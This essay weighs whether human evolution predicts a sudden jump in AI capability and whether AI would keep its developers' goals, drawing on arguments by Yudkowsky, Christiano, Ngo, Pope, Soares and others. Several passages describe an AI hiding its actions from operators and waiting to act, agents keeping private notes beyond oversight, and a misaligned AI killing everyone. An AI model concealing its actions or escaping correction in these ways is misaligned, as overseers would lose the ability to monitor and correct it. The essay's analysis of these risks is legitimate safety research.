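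Someone who favours individual intelligence as the explanation could reply that brains kept improving after they stopped growing. Skulls preserve the size of a brain but very little of its wiring, so a late genetic change could have made people more intelligent without leaving a trace in fossils. Such a change might explain why art and complex tools became more common within the past 100,000 years.

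A new gene is a poor explanation for farming. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began to farm independently within several thousand years of each other, although their ancestors had been separate for much longer. The gene would have had to appear in all these places at about the same time. It seems more likely that people everywhere already had the ability to farm and that a change in conditions, such as the warmer and more stable climate after the last ice age, made it worthwhile.

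### Yudkowsky's attempt to divide the credit

In his 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky tries to work out how much of humans' lead over other apes comes from better brains. He first argues that brain size can't be the main cause. If enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain fourfold were enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner, because organ size can change quickly under strong selection pressure. He concludes that most of the difference between humans and chimps is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning it lies in how the brain processes information.

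Herculano-Houzel's work offers another reason why the brain grew so slowly. If a larger brain needed more energy than raw food could supply, our ancestors' brains would have stayed small until cooking or some other change in diet removed the limit. Brain size could then have mattered a great deal, even though it changed slowly. Yudkowsky may still be right about algorithms, but this slow growth is weaker evidence for his view than he suggests.

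He also uses the brain's energy needs to argue that better thinking kept bringing benefits. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20 per cent. If further thinking brought little benefit, evolution should favour a smaller brain and leave more energy for other uses, such as the immune system. But as humans evolved, their brains grew larger and used more energy. Yudkowsky infers that more thinking must have helped our ancestors to survive and have children, and that larger brains must have helped them to think.

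This argument seems sound, but it doesn't show what the extra thinking was for. A larger brain might have helped its owner invent a better trap or learn from his aunt how to make one. Either benefit would favor larger brains, so the argument can't show how much individual intelligence and culture each contributed.

Yudkowsky recognizes this problem when he discusses gains that a species can make only once. Humans have nuclear weapons and chimps don't, but humans are also far more numerous and can talk to each other. The more of humans' lead we attribute to population and writing, the less we can attribute to larger brains and better algorithms.

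He gives an example of how the first ability to share knowledge could matter more than later improvements to it. A simplified version assumes that each person can discover one unit of knowledge and that a society is as capable as its best-informed member:

- If 100 million people share nothing, the best-informed person has 1 unit.
- If 1,000 people each learn 1 per cent of what the others discover, each has about 11 units. They outdo the 100 million who share nothing.
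- If 100 million people each learn 1 per cent of what the others discover, each has about 1 million units.
- If the same 100 million people share everything, each has 100 million units.

Going from sharing no knowledge to sharing 1 per cent of it multiplies the best-informed person's knowledge by about a million, while going from 1 per cent to perfect sharing multiplies it by only another hundred. If language did something like this for our ancestors, most of the human lead over other apes could come from a step that nobody can repeat.

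Yudkowsky objects that later improvements in communication seem to have mattered more than this model allows. Printing carried knowledge further than speech or handwriting, and much of the growth, including the Industrial Revolution, came after it. That is hard to explain if the large gain came when people first began to talk. The objection is fair, but population, trade and science were also growing when printing arrived, so it is hard to say how much of the growth printing caused.

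He is less convinced that humans have crossed a similar threshold of generality. A human can think about the number thirty-seven and a chimp apparently can't, but some people study linear algebra and never understand it. If there is a point beyond which a mind can understand anything, he thinks we haven't reached it. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimps, which allows for minds more general than ours.

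Yudkowsky accepts that our ancestors probably crossed some thresholds. He doubts that a species as young as ours is already 99 per cent of the way across any of them, and he is extremely sceptical that all the big ones are behind us. He also admits that such one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from records of growth. This difficulty applies to his own doubts as well as to the theories he criticizes.

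### Why the explanations are hard to separate

The three explanations are compatible. *The lemur baseline* makes the same point about the proposed reasons primates evolved large brains, which include general intelligence, finding food and living in groups. A brain that evolved for one of these reasons can later prove useful for the others.

Learning from others may make a species more intelligent. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. They tested zoo animals so that both species would have similar surroundings, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. They think this is because species that often learn from others also evolve better ways of learning alone. The two species may differ in other ways, but if they are right, culture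 caused part of the difference in individual intelligence.

Among humans the causes are even harder to separate, because everyone grows up in a culture. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that a child raised without one would develop few of the mental skills that distinguish people from apes. Any adult who takes an intelligence test has spent years absorbing language, numbers and other people's methods, so the result can't show how that person would think without them.

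Researchers can try the opposite experiment and give an ape more culture. The apes in Herrmann's study had grown up in close contact with people but copied demonstrated solutions far less often than toddlers did. Living among humans isn't enough to make apes copy as often as toddlers. The result doesn't establish whether the apes lacked general intelligence, a particular skill at imitation or the wish to copy someone.

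Language is also hard to isolate as a cause. Speech leaves no fossils, and estimates of when people began to talk differ by hundreds of thousands of years. If language came early, something else must explain the long delay before farming. If it came late, it could be the one-time gain that sped up change, but it would still have required a brain able to learn it and other people to talk to.

Even with a perfect record of the past, we might not be able to divide the credit for human abilities between better brains and better communication. Suppose, for illustration, that better brains alone would have made our ancestors twice as capable and better communication alone ten times as capable, but the two together made them a thousand times as capable. Most of the gain would then come from the combination. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with chimps that could transfer skills directly from one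 brain to another. He thinks they probably still wouldn't understand linear algebra after a million years. But a human who grew up alone on an island, with no one to learn from, wouldn't get very far with it either.

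## Does human history predict a sudden gain in AI capability?

Researchers disagree about what set humans apart, but by evolution's standards the results came suddenly. In the hundreds of millions of years after animals first appeared, the highest speed any of them reached rose to a little over 300 kilometres an hour, the speed of a diving falcon. Humans passed that speed in the 1920s, and by 1969 they had reached almost 40,000 kilometres an hour in a returning Apollo capsule. The highest altitude reached by any animal rose from about 11 kilometres, where vultures have flown, to the distance of the Moon. The heaviest load an animal could carry through the air was an eagle's few kilograms, whereas a Saturn V rocket could send 40-odd tonnes towards the Moon.

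Natural selection worked the same way throughout, yet human abilities rose suddenly above the earlier trend. Gradient descent also repeats one simple procedure, so an AI's abilities might rise above their trend without any change in how developers train it. According to *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, human evolution is the evidence people usually give for expecting sudden jumps in AI. It shows that a steady process can have sudden results, but we can't tell from one example how often that happens.

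### Evolution wasn't selecting for technology

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in a 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*. A chimp's survival doesn't depend much on inventing technology, doing science or building up a culture. Selection would therefore have done little to favour these abilities, and some fairly simple change might have made chimps much better at all three. Once the abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, selection started to favour them and they improved quickly.

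Evolution can't select a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know, even if their group gains a great deal. Christiano concludes that whatever a process selects for tends to improve gradually, while everything else can change abruptly. If someone who has cooked every day for ten years moves to Madrid, her Spanish may improve dramatically, but that is no reason to expect a leap in her cooking. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to grow fairly smoothly.

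He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Growth would still be fast, because doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year, several times the highest rate the world economy has ever sustained.

### Would developers make the same mistake?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo (2020) split Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimps, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and Ngo gave it a 50 per cent chance of being true. The second is that people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs, and he gave it 30 per cent. Christiano's argument requires both, which would have a probability of only 15 per cent if the claims were independent. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards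 expecting a very fast takeoff, because he thought the arguments were speculative and left out most of what matters.

On the first question, he considered three reasons why other animals have so little culture:

- **It wouldn't help them much (40 per cent).** Culture might be of little use to animals without human-level social skills and general skills such as memory and abstraction.
- **Evolution didn't select for it (45 per cent).** Language is useless without both a speaker and a listener, and listeners have to worry about lies. This is the reason that fits Christiano's argument best.
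- **It was too complex for them (15 per cent).** Human infants learn language in a very sophisticated way, which may depend on other skills that had to evolve first.

The first reason could produce a jump even if selection never changed direction. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will last for about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it lasts for about 20, and at 99 per cent for about 100. A small improvement in copying can therefore make culture much more useful. However, some skills are easier to copy than others. A species that gradually got better at copying might start to retain fishing methods long before it could retain methods of building houses, so its culture as a whole could still grow smoothly.

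Ngo had doubts about the second reason, because animals help each other in ways that raise the same problem of trust. Such behaviour may have started among relatives and then spread, and language could have done the same. But he found it plausible that chimps would acquire useful cultural skills if people spent a few thousand years breeding them for it.

Ngo's second question is whether developers could overlook an important idea. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which criticized an early type. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help a chimp. If researchers overlook an idea for years while computers get faster, it could have a much larger effect when somebody finally tries it.

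Whether AI capability jumps suddenly depends on how ideas and computing power combine. If more computing power can substitute for a missing idea, its steady growth will smooth out progress. If a good idea becomes more valuable with more computing power, a late discovery will cause a larger jump. Ngo thought AI had probably moved from the first case towards the second, but he was very unsure.

Developers may also be unable to train directly for a capability they want, since they can reward only what they can measure. They might instead train an AI on easily measured tasks and hope that it learns something more general. Any general capability would then be a by-product of training, much as the human ability to do science was a by-product of selection for survival.

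That is the best answer to Christiano, because we can accept what he says about evolution and deny only that developers are so different from evolution. The answer is weaker for abilities that developers can see and sell. If a model becomes a little better at planning, customers will probably notice, and its maker will try to improve it further.

### Yudkowsky's case for a core worth finding

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the same essay. Yudkowsky agreed that evolution never tried to make chimps useful, but he thought chimps are useless mainly because they aren't general. He argued that building the first nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and no animal was going to evolve a separate instinct for each. Humans could build one with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people.

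Few genes separate humans from chimps, and most chimp genes had proved useful only for living as chimps. Yudkowsky infers that a small addition to a chimp-like brain can open up a huge range of new fields at once. He considers this a fact about how minds can work, regardless of what evolution was selecting for, and thinks an AI project could come across the same addition.

Christiano expects a powerful AI to follow a slightly weaker one that has already changed the world almost as much. Yudkowsky calls this a "massively invalid reasoning step", because chimps have at least 95 per cent of our "brain tech" and less than 10 per cent of our impact. He knows of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth as many transactions. He adds that the Wright brothers did not build earlier prototypes that flew 80 per cent slower.

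Bitcoin isn't a very good comparison for AI, because people choose a currency partly for how many others already use it. Translation software doesn't depend on other users in this way, and a program that is almost as good as the best one can do almost as much work. The Wright Flyer is a better example of a sudden gain, since a machine either gets off the ground or doesn't. Whether AI is more like translation or flight probably depends on the task. For example, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it does from its operators has good reason to wait, as Yudkowsky notes, while one that can hide everything may act.

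He also conceded that progress towards generality should look at least somewhat different when people aim for it, and he described GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as general in a "weirdly shallow" way. He found it very plausible that the first truly general AI would be simpler than a chimp's brain. But he didn't think that would give the world years of warning, because developers could quickly run such a system with 100 times as much computing power. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until AI suddenly killed everyone.

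The years since that debate have so far fit Christiano's picture better. Language models became useful for paid work while they were still poor at many things, and Anthropic now relies on Claude for much of its own research. Yudkowsky had allowed for this, writing that shallower systems might come first and last a few years, but that this wouldn't make a mind as general as ours any less possible. We can't infer from steady progress to date whether a core of such general intelligence remains to be found, but that progress does make it less likely that the core will arrive in a world with no experience of fairly general AI.

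### What an animal learns dies with it

Christiano's argument is about what evolution selected for, while Pope's is about the learning that was lost between generations. An animal may learn a great deal in its life, but nearly all of that is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry over. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they learned, so their discoveries could build up at the speed of learning instead of the much slower speed of genetic change. On this account, individual brains had been improving smoothly all along, and the jump came when culture removed a single obstacle, the loss of knowledge at death.

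Pope supports this with an estimate that assumes a brain makes two updates a second, each a small change that stores something new. A generation of 20 years is about 630 million seconds, so a brain makes roughly 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes one step. If culture preserves only one update in 10,000, about 120,000 remain. Pope rounds this down to conclude that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

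The calculation works only if one brain update is worth at least one evolutionary step. Pope thinks it probably is, because he thinks the brain has a better method of learning, but he doesn't measure it. One update might record where somebody left a spear. One evolutionary step tests the genes of a whole population over entire lifetimes, against hunger, disease and rivals. If an update is worth much less than a step, culture's advantage shrinks:

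| Value of one brain update, in evolutionary steps | Speed of culture compared with evolution, if one update in 10,000 survives |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 120,000 times as fast |
| 1/1,000 | about 120 times as fast |
| 1/120,000 | about the same |

The archaeological record is another reason for doubt. If culture had always been 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution, each generation would have gained as much as evolution does in 2 million years. Yet people kept making stone tools for most of our species' history. For most of that time, culture must have preserved far less than one update in 10,000, or preserved updates of little value. Culture has clearly changed faster than genes in recent centuries, so Pope's general point holds, but he doesn't explain why the speed-up took so long.

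Pope argues that AI training contains no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into one large training run, instead of starting millions of tiny models and deleting each one. They do discard some computation by training each new model from scratch, but each model uses so much more than the last that there is little to recover. If each model used four times as much computation as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only a third as much as the newest (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …). Reusing all of that computation would add a third to the newest model's total, compared with the 100,000-fold gain that Pope estimates for culture.

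Pope says that to repeat the human jump, a developer would have to build an obvious inner optimizer whose training objective left out human values, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer optimizer, and let it run without supervision. He thinks this would be a terrible idea even for someone who cared only about capabilities. Researchers have tried training methods with two nested loops. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computation in the inner loop as in the outer loop, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

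Pope thinks that if we know why humans made their jump, and the cause is missing from AI development, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI at all. He compares evolution to an imaginary car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars sometimes explode. Other manufacturers are worried until they learn that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and fit armed landmines as hubcaps. Normal manufacturers might still have to worry about fuel tanks, but EVO-Inc.'s crash records wouldn't help them, because landmines caused those explosions.

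Pope allows for a fast takeoff in which AI systems speed up AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. Progress might speed up sharply once AI contributed more than people did. But he expects a smaller jump than the one human culture produced, because neither feedback loop would suddenly release a learning process many thousands of times faster than anything before it. Developers could also experiment with early versions of both loops. He thinks AI would gain abilities mainly in fields where it had gathered new data, since humans became so versatile by expanding what they could learn from.

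### Kulveit's doubts about the history

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment, calls Pope's account of evolution something between "speculative" and "wrong". Animals already have many ways of passing on more than genes. Parents teach their young or let them imitate, mothers' hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Kulveit also points to mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another do the same. About a tenth of the cells in two regions of a monkey's brain are mirror neurons, which suggests to him that imitation could carry a lot of information. If passing on more learning was such an easy gain, he finds it suspicious that animals with these abilities did not evolve to do it.

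Pope answered that these channels already carried as much as they could. A young beaver that inherits a dam starts with an advantage, but its grandparents had the same one, so beavers don't get further ahead with each generation. Human culture allowed each generation to start ahead of the last. Kulveit thought animals could have passed on more but would have gained too little from it, which would leave Pope with no explanation of why humans began to gain so much.

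The beaver example seems to support Pope. Mirror neurons also aren't strong evidence of a wide channel, since chimps are much worse than toddlers at copying a demonstrated solution. But Kulveit's question about what changed for humans is a good one, and Pope says he wasn't mainly trying to explain why humans in particular became exceptional.

Kulveit thinks the important event may have been the start of a second kind of evolution, in which ideas and practices compete to be copied. He compares this to the point at which a disease begins to spread. Suppose each person who knows a practice teaches it to 0.9 others on average. After 20 rounds of teaching, 100 practitioners dwindle to about 12. If the average is 1.1 instead, they grow to about 670. A practice can also improve as it spreads.

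He also imagines a world in which repeating a particular string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes our ancestors 50 per cent fitter. They might have been well able to pass the string on for a million years without ever finding it. If human culture began with a lucky discovery like this, such as symbolic language, its history would look more like a jump than the widening of a channel. Kulveit compares language to a modem, which lets an old telephone wire carry far more data than anyone could send by voice.

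Specialists still disagree about how much of human culture comes from copying, so Pope's explanation can't be as settled as his conclusion requires. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks other scholars exaggerate the role of copying. In *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, Moore and Tennie (2025) agree with him that people also build culture through individual learning and by changing their surroundings, but they think he plays down copying too much.

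Kulveit therefore rejects the first half of Pope's conditional, the claim that we know why humans made their jump. Pope replied that he needed only the weaker claim that a large stock of wasted learning was necessary for the jump, even if other things were necessary too. Kulveit objected that making the claim more general made it less informative about AI. That seems right, but uncertainty about the cause also weakens predictions of a jump that are based on human history. Kulveit is sceptical of strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

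### Are Pope's exceptions the same thing again?

Mowshowitz accepts more of Pope's history but objects to how Pope applies it. He argues that AI systems that contribute to AI research are very like people who work out how to train other people, and that AI systems that look for new training data are like people who write lessons for their children. Pope had attributed the human jump in capability to processes of this kind, so in Mowshowitz's view Pope ruled out the human precedent and then allowed two exceptions that amount to the same thing.

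Pope thinks the resemblance is low for the first loop and moderate for the second. He thinks people should forecast by working out what caused each outcome and carrying over only the parts that play the same role in both, rather than by adding up resemblances. For example, a stronger learning process that runs for longer makes more progress in both evolution and AI. This predicts a leap in human evolution, because with culture humans suddenly made use of far more learning than before, but in AI it predicts more of the steady improvement that developers already get by using more computing power.

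He is right that similar-looking processes can have different results, but Mowshowitz's comparison still shows that Pope's argument covers only one kind of jump. Pope acknowledged this in an exchange with Byrnes in the comments under his essay. Byrnes suggested looking at the whole AI industry instead of a single developer. Companies run powerful training processes and the rest of the industry copies whatever works best, so the industry acts as a slow, weak outer optimizer. Pope replied that he didn't expect any developer suddenly to get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than anyone before. Byrnes called this "kinda a strawman", because a better algorithm or a new way of learning could let one training run greatly surpass earlier ones. Pope agreed that such jumps were more likely than a repeat of the human one.

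Byrnes's candidate is open-ended learning without new data, as in his example of the mathematicians locked in a building. A school could pass on every textbook perfectly for a thousand years and end up with the same textbooks. To add knowledge, somebody has to discover something and recognize that it is right. If discovery was the harder step for AI in 2023, Pope's claim that models already had the benefits of culture was true but incomplete, because they had received most of what people had written down but were still bad at adding to it.

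### Do today's AI agents have this bottleneck?

In 2023, Kulveit suggested explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking in a new conversation whether it had retained the information. It wouldn't have, although a person would. Pope's account of waste covers developers' training computation but leaves out what models learn during use. When a model solves a difficult problem for one customer and then starts afresh with the next, what it learned is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

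AI agents that keep notes can avoid some of this loss. Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of an agent, and one copy in 1,000 finds a useful trick each day. If the copies share notes, they all start the next morning with 100 new tricks that would otherwise be lost. A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn*, a later attempt to reconcile the two sides, makes a similar comparison. The commenter imagines a model that learns to think in its own internal code, but whose copies can't at first exchange messages in it. When developers allow the exchange, the copies acquire something like a culture.

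A second channel is training new models on text that older ones wrote. Developers were already doing this in 2023, and Pope listed several examples, including a method in which a model rewrites texts and then trains on the results. He admitted that this channel was more like human culture than the first.

These changes do seem to remove Pope's bottleneck, but probably from a less wasteful starting point. Early humans had very little culture. An AI agent starts with much of what people have published, so 100 new tricks add only a little to what it has already learned. People at the company also choose which outputs go into the next round of training, and they can delete a shared notebook. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* uses "slack" to mean the room a learning process has to develop before anyone corrects it. Agents with private notes have more slack than a chatbot without lasting memory,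 but far less than evolution left our ancestors.

Pope's distinction between a head start and growing gains suggests a test of whether this matters. Researchers could give one group of agents an earlier group's notes, let them add to the notes before passing them to a third group, and so on, without changing the underlying model. If the tenth group did no better than the second, the notes would provide only a head start, as an inherited dam does for beavers. If each group improved more than the one before, the agents would have something much closer to human culture, and Pope would have a good reason to change his mind.

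### How much one case can show

Christiano put a limit on how far the human example should move anyone. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the idea that general intelligence tends to arrive in jumps, whatever process produces it. Suppose too that there is a probability p that evolution would have produced the human jump anyway, for reasons that don't apply to AI. Observing the jump can then multiply her odds by at most 1/p:

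| p, the chance of a human jump for reasons that don't apply to AI | Largest multiplier for her odds | Her new probability, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 20 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33 per cent |
| 0.25 | 4 | 50 per cent |
| 0.1 | 10 | 71 per cent |

Pope puts p close to 1, so he says the human jump is no evidence. Mowshowitz objects that people would have drawn conclusions if civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress, so the actual history must be some evidence. Pope calls a world of such slow progress almost impossible and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how learning processes gain capabilities. Their positions are closer than they sound, because if a jump was almost certain either way, we learn very little from seeing one, even though its absence would have been astonishing.

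Kulveit's objections make a p near 1 look overconfident. A p of 0.1 looks too low, since Christiano and Pope each offer a plausible reason why evolution in particular would have produced a jump. A p between 0.25 and 0.5 seems reasonable. This would raise this person's probability from 20 per cent to at most 50 per cent if p is 0.25, or 33 per cent if p is 0.5. That is a substantial change, but it concerns only whether capabilities jump. Another reason to be careful is that only a species that has made such a leap can argue about it, so we would find one in our past however rare they were.

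Human history is even less help with timing. Yudkowsky notes that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, and he treats that as equivalent to about a month of AI development. But the equivalent depends on which period of history we compare with AI development. Suppose AI development takes ten years in all. The 10,000 years become about 13 minutes if those ten years stand for the 4 billion years since life began, six days if they stand for the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimps, and four months if they stand for the 300,000 years of *Homo sapiens*.

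The size of a jump also depends on the trend it departs from. Yuri Gagarin's flight to 327 kilometres in 1961 was far above the height any animal has flown. AI Impacts compared it with earlier records set by rocket aircraft and found that it was 23 years ahead of their trend. That is still a large jump, but it would have surprised engineers who followed those records much less than someone who had studied only animal flight. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* also reports a jump in the height of Egyptian pyramids at the Pyramid of Djoser, which was the first sign of faster growth. After that period of growth, nobody built anything taller than the tallest pyramid for nearly 4,000 years.

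Ngo warns that most technologies are also imperfect comparisons, because AI depends directly on computing power, which keeps getting exponentially cheaper, and few other technologies depend so directly on a resource like that. He suggests looking at fields that rely on DNA sequencing, whose cost has also fallen exponentially. We would probably learn more about how suddenly AI might improve from a dozen histories of such fields than from further argument about chimps.

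## Did humans keep the goals evolution selected for?

A sudden gain in ability would matter much less if the AI kept the goals its developers wanted it to have. Soares uses human evolution a second time to argue that it wouldn't. The comparison goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection favoured apes whose behaviour spread their genes, so it selected for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It gave them drives, such as hunger, lust and affection for their young, that usually resulted in descendants. Apes couldn't have pursued fitness deliberately, because they couldn't understand it.
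3. Humans became able to understand it.
4. They didn't adopt it as their goal. They kept the old drives and found ways to satisfy them without spreading their genes, such as having sex with contraception.
5. Developers also shape an AI by selecting for good behaviour. It might therefore acquire drives that produce good behaviour only in conditions like those of its training, and keep them even after it understands what its developers wanted.

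Biologists worked out inclusive fitness only in the 1960s, so few people have ever had the chance to adopt that concept as a goal. But people have known for thousands of years that sex leads to children, and they could have aimed to leave as many descendants as possible.

### Soares's imaginary offers

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that finds safe places with plenty of food better than your instincts can. The offer includes just enough extra attractiveness to make up for any advantage an eye for art gives you in attracting partners. Someone who wanted only to spread their genes would accept, but Soares says he certainly wouldn't.

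He also asks whether you would protest if your children moved from bodies with genes to silicon. By the standard of genetic fitness, the move would destroy almost all their value, but most parents would presumably still love them. Finally, he asks whether you would agree to die so that something made of your atoms could spread your genes as effectively as possible.

A refusal isn't conclusive, because a fitness maximizer might also have good reason to distrust strangers who offer to alter its brain. But few specialists seem to think that people are fitness maximizers. Yudkowsky says in an older essay, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, that organisms carry out their inherited adaptations even in conditions those adaptations didn't evolve for. A commenter under Soares's post adds that in the late 1980s evolutionary psychologists rejected fitness maximization as a description of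 how people decide.

Soares separates this claim from the more controversial one that the future wouldn't be very good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness. He expects a small mismatch between an AI's goals and ours to grow as the AI gains more options. For example, for most of history a parent who loved her children and a parent who wanted to spread her genes would have acted much the same, but they would disagree completely about silicon children, who wouldn't carry their genes.

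### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala disputes the first step. He argues that natural selection favours particular traits, and that which traits it favours depends on the environment. When soot blackened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again.

Sotala imagines a breeder who likes pale moths and chooses which ones may breed. Each copy of the gene for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, while each copy of the gene for darkness leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitness of the two genes, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale moths. But the breeder is breeding for paleness, so it would be odd to say that he is breeding for fitness.

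On this view, selection gave people many separate desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and people still have all of these desires. Sotala doesn't think contraception is a break with the past either. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to have small families, and some have killed newborns they couldn't support. Farmers can put children to work and tend to have more of them. People may always have weighed having children against other things they wanted.

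The breeder comparison has a weakness, however. The gene for paleness spreads only because the breeder likes pale moths, but nobody chose dark moths in the cities. They spread because they survived and reproduced more often, and any other trait that helped as much would have spread too. So it seems fair to call reproductive success the target, as shorthand. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything but thinks this makes the analogy with AI more worrying, because an AI might decide that human wishes are also too incoherent to count as clear goals, and might not care about them anyway.

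In a later exchange, Sotala accepted that behaviour that serves a purpose in one setting may stop serving it in another. But he rejected the stronger claim that human history is a reason to expect an AI's behaviour to diverge almost beyond recognition from what its developers wanted. He thinks developers could train an AI towards one goal from the start, whereas selection gave humans a mixture of competing desires.

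### More people, smaller families

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges evolution's success at alignment by how things turned out rather than by what people want. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. By the standard of copying genes, human intelligence was an enormous success, whereas the human extinction that people fear from AI would be a complete failure by human standards.

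A commenter on a follow-up discussion, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), points out that human genes have made a great many copies of themselves without building bodies that share their "goal". Cannell also notes that people have used something like condoms for at least 5,000 years.

Cannell adds that if intelligence often made a species stop reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of civilizations built by dinosaurs or elephants. The lack of ruins is weak evidence, because we also don't know of any other species that reached that stage and survived. He acknowledges that if such failures were common, only a species that had escaped one could be here to discuss them.

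Both sides can cite current population figures. The United Nations estimates that about 8.3 billion people are alive and that the number is still rising, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). But the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself, and more than half of all countries are below that, according to *Global Population to Peak This Century*, a summary of the UN figures by the think tank IISD.

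Global fertility may already have fallen below replacement level. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes a 2026 study by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick. They calculate at most 2.19 births per woman for 2026, compared with the UN's projection of 2.23. They put the global replacement rate at about 2.20, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries, but admit that such a small difference could be a measurement error. They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, while the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084.

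A population can keep growing after families shrink because its size depends partly on how many people were born decades ago. Suppose a population has 3 billion people under 30, 2 billion aged 30 to 60 and 1 billion aged 60 to 90, and that everyone lives to 90. If each generation from now on has just enough children to replace itself, the population will still grow from 6 billion to 9 billion over 60 years, as larger generations replace smaller, older ones.

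The population total therefore partly reflects earlier choices and the medicine and farming that kept more children alive. Cannell can cite it as evidence that human drives have served our genes very well, while Soares can cite the birth rate, which shows what people do when they have more control over family size. Many choose to have fewer children than they could afford.

Commenters under Cannell's post also objected to measuring success by population size. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, even if the whole population shrinks. Suppose 100 people carry one version of a gene and 100 carry another. A generation later, 150 people carry the first version and 300 carry the second. The first version has gained 50 carriers, but its share has fallen from 50 to 33 per cent, and if this continues it will almost disappear. Someone who could raise six children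 but chooses to have two likewise gives up some of their genes' share in the next generation, however large the population is.

Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calls it misleading to equate natural selection with differences in how many offspring individuals have, which is a reason to be careful with both counts. A trait is an adaptation if its design helped ancestors reproduce more than individuals with other designs. The size of someone's family today therefore wouldn't show whether their desires evolved to produce a large one.

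Cannell replied to the commenters that the exact measure doesn't matter as long as humans aren't a failure by it. That's a reasonable answer to someone who uses evolution to predict that AI will cause human extinction, but it doesn't address Soares's narrower claim that people understood fitness and didn't adopt it as their goal.

If people have small families partly because of inherited preferences, selection may eventually favour those who want more children. Cannell thinks something like this would happen if people's other drives to reproduce failed too often. But that would take many generations, and a change in people's drives wouldn't show that they had kept the original goal. Developers may not have time for such a slow correction if a misaligned AI can already do serious damage.

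### Existence as the goal

Katja Grace defends a similar conclusion in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), though she accepts that people today aren't trying to have as many children as they can, or this would be "a time of fifty-child families". Her argument uses a broad sense of natural selection, which favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and even rocks at the bottom of a mountain. Humans might spread to other galaxies and last for an extremely long time. Grace finds it striking that makeshift drives like ours could take us so far, although she also sees a large risk that we will destroy ourselves.

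One reply is that selection doesn't work this way, because a gene can spread by helping its carriers at the expense of their group, even if the group eventually dies out. Grace admits that her definition may not match the dictionary's, so the objection is partly about definitions.

A more serious problem is that survival helps with almost any goal, so we couldn't infer from humans colonizing the galaxy that they had kept any particular one. A misaligned AI that survived for a billion years would also do well by Grace's standard, even though its builders would not consider that a success.

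Another commenter asks what we should say if our descendants replace DNA with something else. We could describe past selection as favouring genes made of DNA, or genes made of anything that does the same job. Both descriptions fit the past equally well, but our descendants would count as a success only under the second. The training levels in CoinRun were ambiguous in the same way.

### Pope's separate training runs

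Pope objects to the last step, from humans to AI. The CoinRun researchers tested the same agent they had trained, but the comparison between ancestral and modern humans involves different people. People learn throughout their lives from rewards and from predictions that turn out wrong, so someone who grew up in Tokyo has had very different training from a Stone Age hunter who grew up on the savanna. Pope regards them as the products of two separate training runs, so the difference in their behaviour doesn't show that a single trained system would change its behaviour in a new setting.

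He therefore thinks what a person learns in one lifetime is a better guide to AI training than evolution is. On his account, evolution built a learning process that had no reason to end up with fitness as its goal.

People do gain new options within one lifetime, though. Many of the women who took the contraceptive pill when it went on sale in the United States in 1960 had grown up without it. A woman who took it needn't have changed her goals, since she may always have wanted a small family and lacked a reliable way to have one. A new option can therefore change behaviour without changing goals, but this isn't evidence that she abandoned fitness as a goal, because she never had that goal.

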